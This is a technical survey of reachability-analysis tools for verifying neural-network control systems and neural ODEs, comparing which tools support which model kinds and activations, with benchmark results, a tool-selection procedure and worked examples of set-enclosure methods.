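# Verification tools for neural-network control systems, compared by the kind of model they support

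## Four kinds of model and what a reachability tool computes

Althoff, Frehse and Girard define reachability analysis in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* as computing all the states that a dynamical system can reach from all its initial states and for all admissible inputs and parameters. The states might be the positions and speeds of two cars, or the angle of a pendulum, and the aim is usually to check whether any of them is dangerous. Engineers have applied reachability analysis to automotive control, robotics, electronic circuits and systems biology. Since the late 2010s, research tools such as ReachNN, Verisig, NNV, CORA and JuliaReach have extended it to systems that a neural network controls.

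Neural-network controllers are trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating a human or a conventional controller. Researchers have tried them in vehicles, aircraft collision avoidance and building climate control. Simulation can test such a controller from only some of the infinitely many starting points in an initial region. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that sampled runs cannot establish that no trajectory hits an obstacle. Reachability computation "can sometimes replace an infinite number of simulations", according to the tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014).

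### The models

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes how a state changes from moment to moment:

dx/dt = f(x)

Here x is a list of n numbers, the state variables, and f gives the rate of change of each. Tools generally require f to be at least locally Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in x changes f(x) by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The equation then has exactly one solution from each starting state.

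A pendulum can serve as an example. It is one of the benchmarks in a yearly comparison of verification tools, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results. The pendulum's state is its angle θ from upright and its angular velocity ω. With the benchmark's values for mass, length and gravity, the equations are dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = 2 sin θ + 8T, where T is the torque of a motor. When the motor is off, T is zero and the system is a plain ODE.

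A feed-forward neural network has no clock. It is a function

y = N(x)

composed of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), sigmoid or tanh. The reachability question for a network alone is which outputs a given set of inputs can produce.

A neural-network control system (NNCS) joins a differential equation to a network. A physical process, the plant, follows an equation with a control input u, and the network computes u from the state:

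dx/dt = f(x, u), with u = N(x(kh)) from time kh until time (k+1)h, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The number h is the control period. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) defines the system in essentially this form. The network reads the state at the start of each period, and its output stays constant until the next reading. This is called sample-and-hold. In the pendulum benchmark, the network sets the torque every 0.05 seconds. Real controllers often process the network's input and output, and Wang and colleagues include these steps in the model. Preprocessing might turn two cars' positions into the distance between them. Postprocessing scales or clips the output, so a user who leaves out a scale factor verifies a different system from the real one.

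Some analyses instead assume continuous feedback, where the controller's output follows the state at every instant. The closed loop is then the ODE dx/dt = f(x, N(x)), which contains the network N. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) notes that no real controller can evaluate its network at every instant. The choice of assumption can reverse a verification result. For example, the pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. In the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this under sample-and-hold. But immrax, which supports only continuous feedback, showed that the same controller fails because the pendulum does not enter the safe range in time from one corner of the initial set.

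A neural ODE is a differential equation whose right-hand side is itself a network:

dz/dt = g(z), with g a neural network

*Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two uses of neural ODEs. A designer can replace a stack of similar layers with a neural ODE to make a model smaller. The integration time is then fixed, typically at 1, and only the final state matters. A modeller can also fit a neural ODE to measurements of a dynamical system. The user then chooses the time horizon, and the whole trajectory up to it matters.

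The same paper introduces the general neural ODE (GNODE), a chain of layers of which at least one is a neural ODE and the rest are ordinary network layers. An NNCS feeds its output back into its input, but over K control periods this loop can be unrolled into a chain that alternates between network blocks and plant blocks. Each network block takes the state x and outputs the pair (x, N(x)). Each plant block starts from that pair and runs for a time h with dx/dt = f(x, u) and du/dt = 0, because the control input stays constant. The new x is then the input to the next network block. If f is a neural network, every plant block is a neural ODE and the whole chain is a GNODE. For example, a system that runs for 5 seconds with a control period of 0.1 seconds becomes a chain of 50 network blocks and 50 neural ODEs. If f is not a neural network, the chain has the same structure but is not a GNODE.

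### Reachable sets and why tools enlarge them

Let φ(x₀, t) be the state at time t of the trajectory that starts in x₀, and let X₀ be the set of initial states. The reachable set at time t is

R(t) = { φ(x₀, t) : x₀ in X₀ }

and the reachable set over an interval is the union of R(t) over all times t in it. For a network on its own, the counterpart is the set of all N(x) with x in the input set.

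No algorithm can decide, for every nonlinear system, which states are reachable. A differential equation can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If the target is the set of states that encode "the machine has halted", a procedure that could always tell whether a trajectory enters the target would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) gives this argument, and it holds even for fairly simple equations. In *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations*, Graça and Zhong (2021) constructed suitable equations that have two state variables, use only elementary functions, and still simulate the machine under small perturbations. An NNCS can express at least as much as a nonlinear ODE, so Huang and colleagues conclude that its reachability problem is undecidable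 too.

The halting argument needs unlimited time, whereas verification tools usually check a system's behaviour only up to a deadline. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, recall that even this bounded problem is undecidable for simple hybrid automata, which are systems that switch between several differential equations. They relax the problem by allowing a tool to answer either "safe", which is exact, or "δ-unsafe", which means that some perturbation of size at most δ would make the system unsafe. This relaxed problem is decidable for a wide range of nonlinear systems. Robustness also helps when there is no deadline. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) presents a logical calculus in which every true robust reachability property has a proof.

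Most tools for NNCS compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain the reachable set and may be larger. A flowpipe is a chain of over-approximations, one for each short time interval, that together cover the whole horizon. (Many papers use "flowpipe" for each segment, so a run yields hundreds of flowpipes.) A method is sound if its computed set contains every reachable state. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe their method as sound and incomplete because the computed set may also contain states that no trajectory visits.

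If such a set does not touch the unsafe region, no trajectory does, and the system is safe. If it does touch the region, the overlap may contain states the system really reaches or only states it never reaches, and the set alone is not enough to tell which. Proving a violation requires at least one real trajectory. JuliaReach starts from a single initial state and computes a narrow enclosure around its trajectory. If the enclosure lies wholly inside the unsafe region at some point, the violation is certain. CORA runs random simulations and then confirms any violation with reachability analysis, because simulations have numerical errors. A violation can also be proved with an under-approximation, a set that contains only states the system really reaches. Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám compute such sets for nonlinear ODEs in *Under-approximate Flowpipes for Non-linear Continuous Systems*.

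### What users ask and what they get back

Nearly all the properties in the benchmarks of Sasaki and colleagues are of three types, sometimes in combination:

- Stay inside. A cart with a rotating weight must keep all four state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. The tool checks that the whole flowpipe lies in this box.
- Avoid. A robot must not enter a square obstacle at any time during 6 seconds. The tool checks that no segment of the flowpipe touches the obstacle.
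- Reach by a deadline. A simple model of a car must get into a small box around the origin within 10 seconds. The usual check is to find a moment at which the entire computed set lies inside the box.

The check for the last type is stricter than the property, because trajectories may all reach the goal but at different times, so that the whole set is never inside it at once. A large over-approximation is also a bigger problem here, since the extra states have to fit inside the goal along with the real ones.

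A run ends in one of three results. "Verified" means that the tool has proved the property for every initial state, "falsified" that it has found a violation, and "unknown" that it has done neither. An unknown result reflects the tool and its settings, and doesn't necessarily mean that the controller is faulty. In one benchmark, a quadrotor (a small drone) with twelve state variables has to climb to a given altitude and stay there. JuliaReach returned "unknown" for initial positions and velocities within ±0.4, although simulations suggested that the controller works. It could prove the property only when the range was reduced to ±0.004. CORA verified the full range in 33 seconds.

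When a result is unknown, the user or the tool commonly splits the initial set into smaller parts and analyses each separately. The property holds if it holds for every part, and a violation in any part falsifies it. Smaller parts give tighter enclosures because a nonlinear function is closer to a straight line over a short range. For the "reach" type, the parts may also arrive at different times. However, the number of runs grows quickly with the number of variables split. Halving the range of every variable turns one run into 16 for a system with four uncertain variables and into 4,096 for one with twelve. For the cart, under one of its three controllers, JuliaReach needed 240 boxes and about 66 seconds. CROWN-Reach took just under an hour to verify the quadrotor with 1,024 boxes, even though it ran them in parallel.

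### The loop that NNCS tools share

Tools for sampled NNCS differ in almost every detail, but Huang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems: A Simulation-Guided Approach* (2020) all describe the same outer loop. It starts with the initial set X₀ and repeats three steps for each control period k:

1. Compute a set Uₖ that contains the network's output N(x) for every x in Xₖ.
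2. Compute a flowpipe for the plant over one control period, for all starting states in Xₖ and all constant inputs in Uₖ. The tool usually cuts the period into several shorter time steps for this.
3. Take the part of the flowpipe that encloses the states at the end of the period, and call it Xₖ₊₁.

Together, the flowpipe segments cover the whole horizon. Soundness carries over from one period to the next. If Xₖ contains every state the system can be in at time kh, and Uₖ contains every output the network can give at that time, then the flowpipe contains every state the system can reach between kh and (k+1)h. Xₖ₊₁ therefore contains every state the system can be in at time (k+1)h.

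The computed set grows larger than the true one for three reasons. First, nonlinear equations seldom have a formula for their solution, so the plant step adds an error margin. Second, the tool re-encloses the result in a simple shape at every step, which adds more error (the wrapping effect). Third, most methods replace each activation function in the network with simpler bounds, and the resulting error builds up from layer to layer.

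The third reason is the lost link between state and control, which can ruin an analysis even when both other steps are exact. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = u, the controller is N(x) = −x, the control period is 0.5 and the state starts between −1 and 1. A state x₀ moves to x₀ − 0.5x₀ = 0.5x₀ in one period, so the true range halves each time. If the tool passes on only the range of the control, which is also −1 to 1, it has to allow for every pairing of state and control, including x = 1 with u = 1, which the controller never produces. The computed range after one period is −1.5 to 1.5, and it grows by half in every further period. After ten periods the true state is within 0.001 of zero, but the computed set extends to about ±58, so a stable system appears unstable.

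A tool can avoid this problem by passing on a relation instead of a range. If it records that u = −x plus or minus a small error e, the plant step gives 0.5x₀ plus or minus 0.5e, and the accumulated error never exceeds e. Wang and colleagues use this difference to sort the tools into two groups. Pure range methods combine an existing network verifier with an existing ODE tool, which makes them easy to build and prove correct, but their errors accumulate when the plant is nonlinear or the initial set is large. Functional methods enclose the current state as a function of the initial state. They usually give tighter flowpipes but take more computing time, because they carry polynomials in many variables through every step.

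How much of the link survives depends partly on the form in which a tool stores its sets. The main forms are these:

- An interval, or in several dimensions a box, gives a lower and an upper bound for each variable and no relation between variables.
- A polytope is the region that a finite list of linear inequalities cuts out.
- A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments, a convex shape that linear maps transform exactly.
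- A polynomial zonotope adds polynomial terms to a zonotope, so that the set can be curved and non-convex.
- A star set consists of a centre and basis vectors whose coefficients satisfy linear constraints.
- A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, the remainder, that together enclose a function over a given domain.
- A pair of linear bounds, which the CROWN family of methods computes, encloses a network between two linear functions of its input.

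## Which tool accepts which kind of model

In 2022 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues sorted 15 verification tools by five kinds of model: ODEs, neural ODEs, networks on their own, NNCS and GNODEs. Their four marks amount to the following. "Yes" means that the tool supports the kind of model, and "no" that it does not. "Adaptable" means that small changes might be enough to support it. "Adapted" means that someone has made such changes and verified at least one example. Tools with identical marks share a row:

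| Tools | ODE | Neural ODE | Network | NNCS | GNODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERAN, Marabou, nnenum, Reluplex, ReluVal | no | no | yes | no | no |
| SpaceEx | yes | adaptable | no | no | no |
| CORA, Flow* | yes | adapted | no | no | no |
| GoTube | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| ReachNN, Sherlock, Verisig, NNV | yes | adaptable | yes | yes | no |
| JuliaReach | yes | adapted | yes | yes | no |
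| NNVODE | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The five tools in the top row check only neural networks. Flow* and SpaceEx analyse ODEs and hybrid systems. GoTube also analyses ODEs, but its bounds hold only with a certain probability. NNVODE is an extension of NNV introduced in the source paper.

A tool got a "yes" for ODEs if it could handle either linear or nonlinear equations, and for networks if it had a method for at least one of fully connected, convolutional or pooling layers. Verisig and JuliaReach are marked "no" for GNODEs, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that either tool might handle some GNODEs after minor modifications, provided that all the ordinary layers are fully connected and use smooth activations such as sigmoid or tanh.

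The neural ODE column needs the most caution. A neural ODE is an ODE, so in theory any ODE tool might accept it, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues warn that in practice such tools may fail on most neural ODEs. They base this on Flow*, which was the fastest tool on a linear neural ODE with two state variables, at about 4 seconds per run, but hit the two-hour limit on all nine runs with nonlinear neural ODEs. JuliaReach and NNVODE finished all nine. The team tried only three to five parameter settings per benchmark and did not claim expertise in every tool, so a specialist might get further with Flow*.

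NNVODE accepts matrix products in the definition of a neural ODE, but Flow* needs a separate equation for each state variable, which makes the model harder to write. For a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons each, every equation written out in full contains 10 outer activation terms, each with 10 inner ones nested in it.

### The classification brought up to date

The CORA row is the most out of date. *Verification of neural networks*, in the CORA v2022 release notes, already lists verification of both networks and neural-network control systems. CORA's *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* gives an example of each: a noisy image of a digit for a network alone, and a car that a network steers into a goal region. The CORA v2026 *Manual*, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, adds graph neural networks.

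NNV and NNVODE no longer need separate rows. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists neural ODEs among the models that NNV itself supports, along with convolutional and recurrent networks.

Several tools are missing from the 2022 list. CROWN-Reach and immrax took part in the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report. Wang and colleagues introduced POLAR-Express in 2023 and compared it with tools including Verisig 2.0 (the successor to Verisig) and RINO. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) presented DeepNNC.

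In the updated table, "(2022)" marks an entry based only on the 2022 classification, and a question mark indicates a point that is unclear from the tools' documentation and the papers named here.

| Tools | ODE | Neural ODE | Network | NNCS | GNODE | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV, with NNVODE | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | deterministic |
| CORA, JuliaReach | yes | adapted (2022) | yes | yes | no (2022) | deterministic |
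| immrax | yes | ? | ? | yes | ? | deterministic |
| CROWN-Reach, POLAR-Express, Verisig 2.0, RINO | ? | ? | ? | yes | ? | deterministic |
| ReachNN, Sherlock, Verisig | yes (2022) | adaptable (2022) | yes (2022) | yes | no (2022) | deterministic |
| DeepNNC | ? | ? | ? | yes | ? | conditional |
| Flow* | yes | adapted (2022) | no (2022) | no (2022) | no (2022) | deterministic |
| SpaceEx | yes (2022) | adaptable (2022) | no (2022) | no (2022) | no (2022) | deterministic |
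| GoTube | yes (2022) | yes (2022) | no (2022) | no (2022) | no (2022) | statistical |
| ERAN, Marabou, nnenum, Reluplex, ReluVal | no (2022) | no (2022) | yes (2022) | no (2022) | no (2022) | deterministic |

Some of the question marks matter little in practice. For example, CROWN-Reach uses the auto_LiRPA library for the network and Flow* for the plant, so someone with a plain ODE can run Flow* directly.

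The neural ODE entry for immrax is a gap. The tool should be able to accept a neural ODE, since the closed loop under continuous feedback already resembles one, but the competition benchmarks do not include any.

The last column separates proofs from weaker results. GoTube computes confidence intervals for the reachable set, so a small chance remains that the real set is larger. DeepNNC's guarantee depends on an estimated Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a difference between two initial states can grow. The tool evaluates the closed loop at selected initial states and uses the constant to bound the loop's behaviour between them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method is sound if the constant is large enough. DeepNNC estimates it by multiplying the steepest slope between the evaluated points by a safety factor greater than 1. In a finite run, the estimate could still be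 too small if there is a steeper stretch between two points.

### Activation, plant, timing and format

A tool with an NNCS entry in the table may still not accept a particular controller and plant. That often depends on four further features. In the table below, "sampled" means sample-and-hold, and the last column gives the latest version, competition entry or paper with a known date.

| Tool | Activation functions | Plant | Feedback | Input | Latest |
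|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, user-defined | linear, nonlinear; hybrid: ? | sampled | ONNX and four other network formats; SpaceEx plants | v2026 |
| NNV | ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, saturating linear | linear, nonlinear, hybrid; also discrete time | sampled | MATLAB layers, matrices and functions | 2025 entry |
| JuliaReach | continuous | nonlinear | sampled | Julia; network format: ? | 2026 entry |
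| CROWN-Reach | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, custom operators | nonlinear | sampled | ? | 2026 entry |
| immrax | ReLU, sigmoid and tanh in benchmarks | nonlinear | continuous only | JAX; network format: ? | 2026 entry |
| POLAR-Express | continuous | nonlinear | sampled | ? | 2023 paper |
| Verisig 2.0 | sigmoid, tanh | linear, nonlinear | sampled | ? | 2021 paper |
| Verisig | sigmoid, tanh | linear, nonlinear | sampled | ? | 2019 paper |
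| ReachNN, ReachNN* | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | linear, nonlinear | sampled | ? | 2020 paper |
| Sherlock | ReLU | linear, nonlinear | sampled | own network format | 2019 paper |
| RINO | differentiable | nonlinear | sampled | ? | ? |
| DeepNNC | Lipschitz continuous | Lipschitz continuous | sampled | black box | 2023 paper |

The entries for POLAR-Express and RINO come from Wang and colleagues, and those for Verisig, Verisig 2.0, ReachNN and Sherlock come from Zhang and colleagues. Both teams were presenting their own tools, and summaries of other tools in such papers can be too narrow, so a tool's own documentation is the better guide where it exists. For example, Wang and colleagues list NNV as supporting only linear plants in discrete time, but its documentation also covers nonlinear ones.

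**Activation functions.** The original Verisig rewrites the network as a hybrid system, which works for smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh but not for ReLU. (Zhang and colleagues list sigmoid and tanh in their overview but mention only sigmoid in their text.) Verisig 2.0 still excludes ReLU because it needs differentiable activations, and ReLU is not differentiable at zero. Sherlock supports only ReLU.

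None of the three tools accepts a network that mixes the two types of activation function. Zhang and colleagues tested controllers for several benchmarks in versions with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, and a mixture of ReLU and tanh. Sherlock has results only for the ReLU versions, and Verisig 2.0 only for sigmoid and tanh. ReachNN* (a later, parallelised version of ReachNN) and DeepNNC accepted all four types, although ReachNN* returned "unknown" for the mixed controller in the third benchmark. Such mixtures are fairly common. For example, the controller for the robot in the 2026 competition uses ReLU in its hidden layers and tanh at the output, which keeps the control input between −1 and 1.

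CORA lets the user define less common activation functions, such as a sine. NNV's *Control Systems* includes an emergency braking system whose controller uses a saturating linear function, which rises in a straight line between a fixed minimum and maximum.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues use a definition of neural ODEs in which the network inside the differential equation has only fully connected layers with smooth activations, such as sigmoid and tanh. Under this definition, a GNODE can have ReLU and convolutional layers only before or after the neural ODE.

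**Plants.** CORA supports both hybrid plants and neural-network controllers, though support for the combination is unconfirmed. Althoff and colleagues describe linear, nonlinear, hybrid and discrete-time systems in CORA, but they list neural-network control systems under continuous dynamics in their manual. Sasaki and colleagues mention only linear and nonlinear plants for CORA's network controllers.

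NNV has the widest documented choice of plant models. NNV's *Neural Network Control Systems* describes five classes of these systems: those with linear or nonlinear plants in continuous time, those with linear or nonlinear plants in discrete time, and those with hybrid automata as plants. For nonlinear and hybrid plants in continuous time, NNV calls CORA, so the quality of the result also depends on CORA's settings.

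How a tool models disturbances has to be checked separately. In one benchmark, a car's acceleration contains an unknown error w between −0.0001 and 0.0001. JuliaReach models w as a constant with an uncertain value, so its proof does not cover an error that varies during a run.

Scaling and other processing around the network can also limit the choice of tool. POLAR-Express accepts rules of the form "if these inequalities hold, apply this formula", where the formula may contain polynomials, sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms and square roots. These rules can express a lookup table, but their conditions must not overlap. In a spacecraft-docking model, Wang and colleagues use this processing to give the network the craft's speed and a speed limit that depends on its position. The competition has a simpler docking controller, which takes only position and velocity as inputs and does its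 scaling in extra linear layers of the network. Any tool that accepts linear layers can handle this kind of scaling.

Of the four tools in the 2026 competition, only immrax is restricted to continuous feedback, so its results do not apply to a controller that samples its state.

In principle, a user can also analyse continuous feedback with an ODE tool by writing the network into the plant's equation. But the equation then contains the same nested activations as a neural ODE, and experience with Flow* suggests that many tools will handle it poorly.

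**Input formats.** NNCS tools have no common file format for a whole problem. For the competition, Sasaki and colleagues supply plants in plain form, such as MATLAB functions, and each team extracts the equations. They provide the networks in the exchange format ONNX, as MATLAB data files and in their original format, but two controllers have no ONNX version. They provide the properties in a plain text file. They suggest using a single file that would also specify the control period and how the controller connects to the plant.

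Until such a format exists, users have to transfer part of the model by hand. CORA reduces this work the most. It imports networks from ONNX, NNet, YML, Sherlock's format and MATLAB's Deep Learning Toolbox, although ONNX import requires additional toolboxes. It also reads plants in SpaceEx format, and users can convert Simulink models to that format. In the NNV documentation, the user builds the controller layer by layer from its weights and enters the plant as matrices or as a MATLAB function.

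### Which tools are still maintained

CORA is the only tool here with a confirmed current version number, v2026. The developers of JuliaReach rewrote its Taylor-model libraries for the 2026 competition, after changes to the Julia compiler had made the old code much slower. The rewrite cut one double-pendulum analysis from 40 minutes to 14. An unmaintained tool can therefore get worse even if its own code doesn't change.

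It is unconfirmed whether ReachNN, Sherlock and Verisig are still maintained. Sasaki and colleagues name Verisig and ReachNN among past entrants, but neither competed in 2025 or 2026. Entry is voluntary, so their absence is weak evidence that maintenance has stopped. NNV also competed in 2025 but not in 2026. Zhang and colleagues ran ReachNN*, Sherlock and Verisig 2.0 for their 2023 paper, so the code worked around that time. It is worth reproducing a published example before using one of these tools today.

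### VerticalCAS: a model outside the standard loop

VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, is one of the 12 benchmarks in the 2026 competition. It tells a pilot once per second whether to climb, descend or do nothing. Another aircraft is approaching, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten steps. The model differs from an ordinary sampled NNCS in several ways:

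- Time advances in steps of one second, and a formula gives the next state directly instead of a differential equation.
- The controller consists of nine ReLU networks, one for each possible advisory. The previous advisory determines which network runs next.
- Each network gives a score to all nine advisories, and the highest score wins. If a set of states lies across the boundary between two advisories, an analysis has to follow both.
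- The pilot may respond to an advisory with any of up to three accelerations.

Neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports this combination, so both teams wrote custom algorithms for it. CORA has classes for discrete-time systems and for networks, but a tool that supports two features separately may not support them together. CROWN-Reach bounds the scores at each step and checks that only one advisory can be selected. Sasaki and colleagues report no VerticalCAS result for immrax.

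All three tools also used a simplified model of the pilot. The original property must hold for every choice of acceleration, and three choices at each of ten steps give up to 59,049 sequences. The organisers allowed tools to fix one choice per step instead, either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed both versions, and JuliaReach analysed only the version with the middle acceleration.

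The simplification changes the result when the aircraft's initial climb rate is −22.5 feet per second. All three tools verified the system with middle accelerations, but CORA and CROWN-Reach found a violation with the worst-case choice. Since the pilot is free to make that choice, the original property is false at this climb rate, and the "verified" results apply only to the simplified model. At −19.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified both versions. This does not prove the original property, because a choice that brings the aircraft closer now may lead to a different advisory later, and another sequence of choices could be worse.

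### Drawing up a shortlist

These steps narrow the choice from the features of the model:

1. Identify the kind of model. For a GNODE, NNV is the only tool with confirmed support. For a neural ODE, start with NNV or JuliaReach and check the layers inside the differential equation. For a network alone, consider the dedicated network verifiers as well as CORA, NNV and JuliaReach. For a plain ODE, CORA, JuliaReach, NNV and Flow* are all candidates. The remaining steps are mainly for NNCS.
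2. Check the timing. If the controller samples its state, drop immrax. If the model assumes continuous feedback, start with immrax. If the plant itself runs in discrete time, start with NNV.
3. List the activation function of every layer, including the output layer. A single ReLU rules out Verisig, Verisig 2.0 and RINO, and a single sigmoid or tanh rules out Sherlock.
4. Check the plant together with the controller. For a hybrid plant under network control, NNV has documented support.
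5. Look for anything outside the standard loop, such as several networks, a choice by highest score, a varying disturbance or nonlinear processing of the network's input. If the documentation does not cover it, allow time for custom code, and note any simplification next to the result.
6. Decide whether the result must be a proof. If so, leave out GoTube and DeepNNC.
7. Rank the remaining tools by recent activity and by how much of the model they can import. Run a supplied example that resembles the model before converting the model itself.

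The competition's robot, for example, has a nonlinear plant, a control period of 0.2 seconds, and a controller with both ReLU and tanh. The sampling rules out immrax, the activations rule out Sherlock, RINO and both versions of Verisig, and the need for a proof rules out DeepNNC. That leaves NNV, POLAR-Express, ReachNN, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, the last three of which have results from 2026. All three accept the model, but only CORA and CROWN-Reach verified both of the robot's controllers. JuliaReach verified only the one trained for robustness.

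## Enclosing the solutions of a differential equation

When the control input is held constant over a control period, the plant step of an NNCS analysis is an ordinary reachability problem over that period, so the methods below work for both a plain ODE and a plant in a closed loop.

### The wrapping effect

Consider this system:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁

Every trajectory moves clockwise on a circle around the origin. A square of initial states, with both variables between −1 and 1, rotates without changing size.

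Suppose a tool stores sets as boxes with sides parallel to the axes and takes steps of 0.1 time units. After one step, the true set is the original square rotated by 0.1 radians. The smallest box around it is cos 0.1 + sin 0.1, or about 1.095, times as wide as the original square, and its corners contain states that no trajectory reaches. The tool starts the next step from this box, so every step multiplies the width by 1.095. After ten steps the box is 2.47 times as wide as the original square, while the smallest box around the true set would be only 1.38 times as wide. After 63 steps, about one full turn, the true set is back where it began, but the computed box is about 300 times too wide.

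Smaller steps make this slightly worse. With steps of 0.01, the tool re-encloses the set 100 times in one time unit, and the growth over that unit rises from 2.47 to 2.69. The underlying problem is that a linear map generally does not turn a box into another box. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) point out in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* that tools that use intervals often have to split them for this reason.

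A zonotope does not grow this way here. The square is centred at the origin and has two generators (the line segments that span a zonotope), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The tool multiplies each generator by the rotation matrix at every step. After ten steps the generators are about (0.54, −0.84) and (0.84, 0.54), both still of length 1, and they span exactly the rotated square.

### Linear systems

The rotating square is an instance of a linear system:

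dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here A and B are matrices and u is an input. Without the input, the state at time t is e^(At)x₀, where x₀ is the initial state and e^(At) is the matrix exponential. For a fixed step h, multiplying by the same matrix e^(Ah) advances every state in the set, so the tool needs to store sets in a form that matrix multiplication preserves.

Tools can store and transform zonotopes efficiently. A zonotope with 20 generators in 10 dimensions can have more than 100,000 faces, but the tool stores and multiplies only 21 vectors. If the input varies within a known set, the tool must also add the displacements that input can cause, which it does by appending generators. The list of generators grows with every step, so the tool eventually merges some of them into a box, which reintroduces a little wrapping.

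SpaceEx, a tool for linear hybrid systems, uses support functions instead. The support function of a set X gives the set's extent in a direction d:

ρ(d) = the largest value of d·x for x in X

To find how far the set extends in a direction d after a linear map M, the tool evaluates the original set's support function in the direction Mᵀd, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M, without constructing the new set. For the rotating square at time 1, the direction (1, 0) becomes (cos 1, sin 1), and the original square extends to cos 1 + sin 1 ≈ 1.38 in that direction. This value is exact, with no wrapping. The user chooses the directions, and the half-spaces they define enclose the set in a polytope. A property that concerns one variable may need only one or two directions, whatever the dimension of the system.

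The tool can also compute the image of a star set under a linear map exactly, by multiplying the centre and the basis vectors by the matrix and leaving the constraints on the coefficients unchanged. Cutting a star set with a half-space only adds a constraint, whereas a zonotope cut in this way is usually no longer a zonotope. However, computing the bounds of a star set requires solving linear optimisation problems.

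All three forms give the set at the end of a step, but a flowpipe must also cover the times in between. A common method joins the sets at the start and end of the step by straight lines and enlarges the result to allow for the curvature of the trajectories. In the rotating example, an enlargement of 0.0018 is enough for a step of 0.1. The tool does not carry this enlargement into the next step, so the enlargements do not accumulate.

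These operations are mostly products of matrices and vectors, so they scale to very large systems. The 2026 ARCH competition included a heated block, modelled by the temperature at each point of a grid. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Linear Continuous Dynamics* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that CORA solved the version with 125,000 variables in 1,193 seconds. CORA combined support functions with Krylov methods, which approximate the product of the matrix exponential and a vector without computing the whole exponential. JuliaReach took 3,180 seconds for the same size but checked only moments 0.02 time units apart. Neither solved the version with a million variables, where a full matrix would occupy eight terabytes.

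The heated block has a convenient structure, and the developers knew it in advance. The competition also generates random linear systems that the developers have not seen, which Althoff, Carraro and colleagues regard as the best test of what ordinary users will experience. CORA solved one with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds, while JuliaReach has no result above 100 variables.

Enclosing the solutions can take much longer when an input varies over time than when it is an unknown constant. For a vibrating beam with 2,000 variables, JuliaReach took under 4 seconds when the load was an unknown constant and 869 seconds when it could vary, because the time steps had to be about 900 times shorter. CORA's time rose only from 37 to 68 seconds. The difference matters for disturbances such as wind, which generally vary during a run.

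### One Taylor-model step

Nonlinear equations bend sets out of shape, so multiplying by a matrix is no longer enough. Flow* and JuliaReach's solver TMJets enclose the solution in a Taylor model, whose polynomial depends on both time and the initial state. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, work through a small example:

dx/dt = x², with x(0) = z between 1 and 1.25, for a step of 1/8

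The check relies on the Picard operator, which takes any candidate trajectory x(t) and returns a new one:

(Px)(t) = z + ∫₀ᵗ x(s)² ds

The true solution is the only trajectory that this operator leaves unchanged. One step then goes as follows:

1. Expand. Applying the operator to the constant z gives the polynomial r(z, t) = z + z²t. Real tools usually include higher powers of t.
2. Guess a remainder. Here the guess is the interval from −1/8 to 1/8, so the candidate set contains every continuous trajectory that stays within 1/8 of r.
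3. Apply the operator to the whole candidate set. Write a trajectory as r + e, where e is its unknown distance from the polynomial. Its square is r² + 2re + e². Since r is at most 1.5 and e lies within ±1/8, the last two terms together lie between −0.375 and 0.391. Integration over at most 1/8 of a time unit shrinks them to between −0.047 and 0.049. Integrating r² gives r back, plus the terms z³t² + z⁴t³/3, which are small and positive.
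4. Check the result. All the new trajectories differ from r by between −0.047 and 0.082. This range lies inside the guessed interval, so the guess is valid.
5. Advance. At t = 1/8, the state lies in z + z²/8 plus the remainder, and the next step starts from this set.

The tool can assume a bound in order to prove it because the check shows that the operator maps the candidate set into itself. By Schauder's fixed-point theorem, the set then contains a trajectory that the operator leaves unchanged, and that trajectory is the solution.

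Once the guess passes the check, the tool can repeat the check with the smaller range as the new guess. A second pass narrows the remainder to about −0.018 to 0.064. The exact solution is z/(1 − zt), and its actual distance from r is between 0 and 0.037.

If the check fails, the tool can enlarge the guess, as *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes, but this does not always help. With a step of 1/2 in the same example, r reaches 2.03, and integrating the term 2re alone turns an error e into slightly more than 2e. The new range is then wider than the guess, however wide the guess is, and only a shorter step can succeed.

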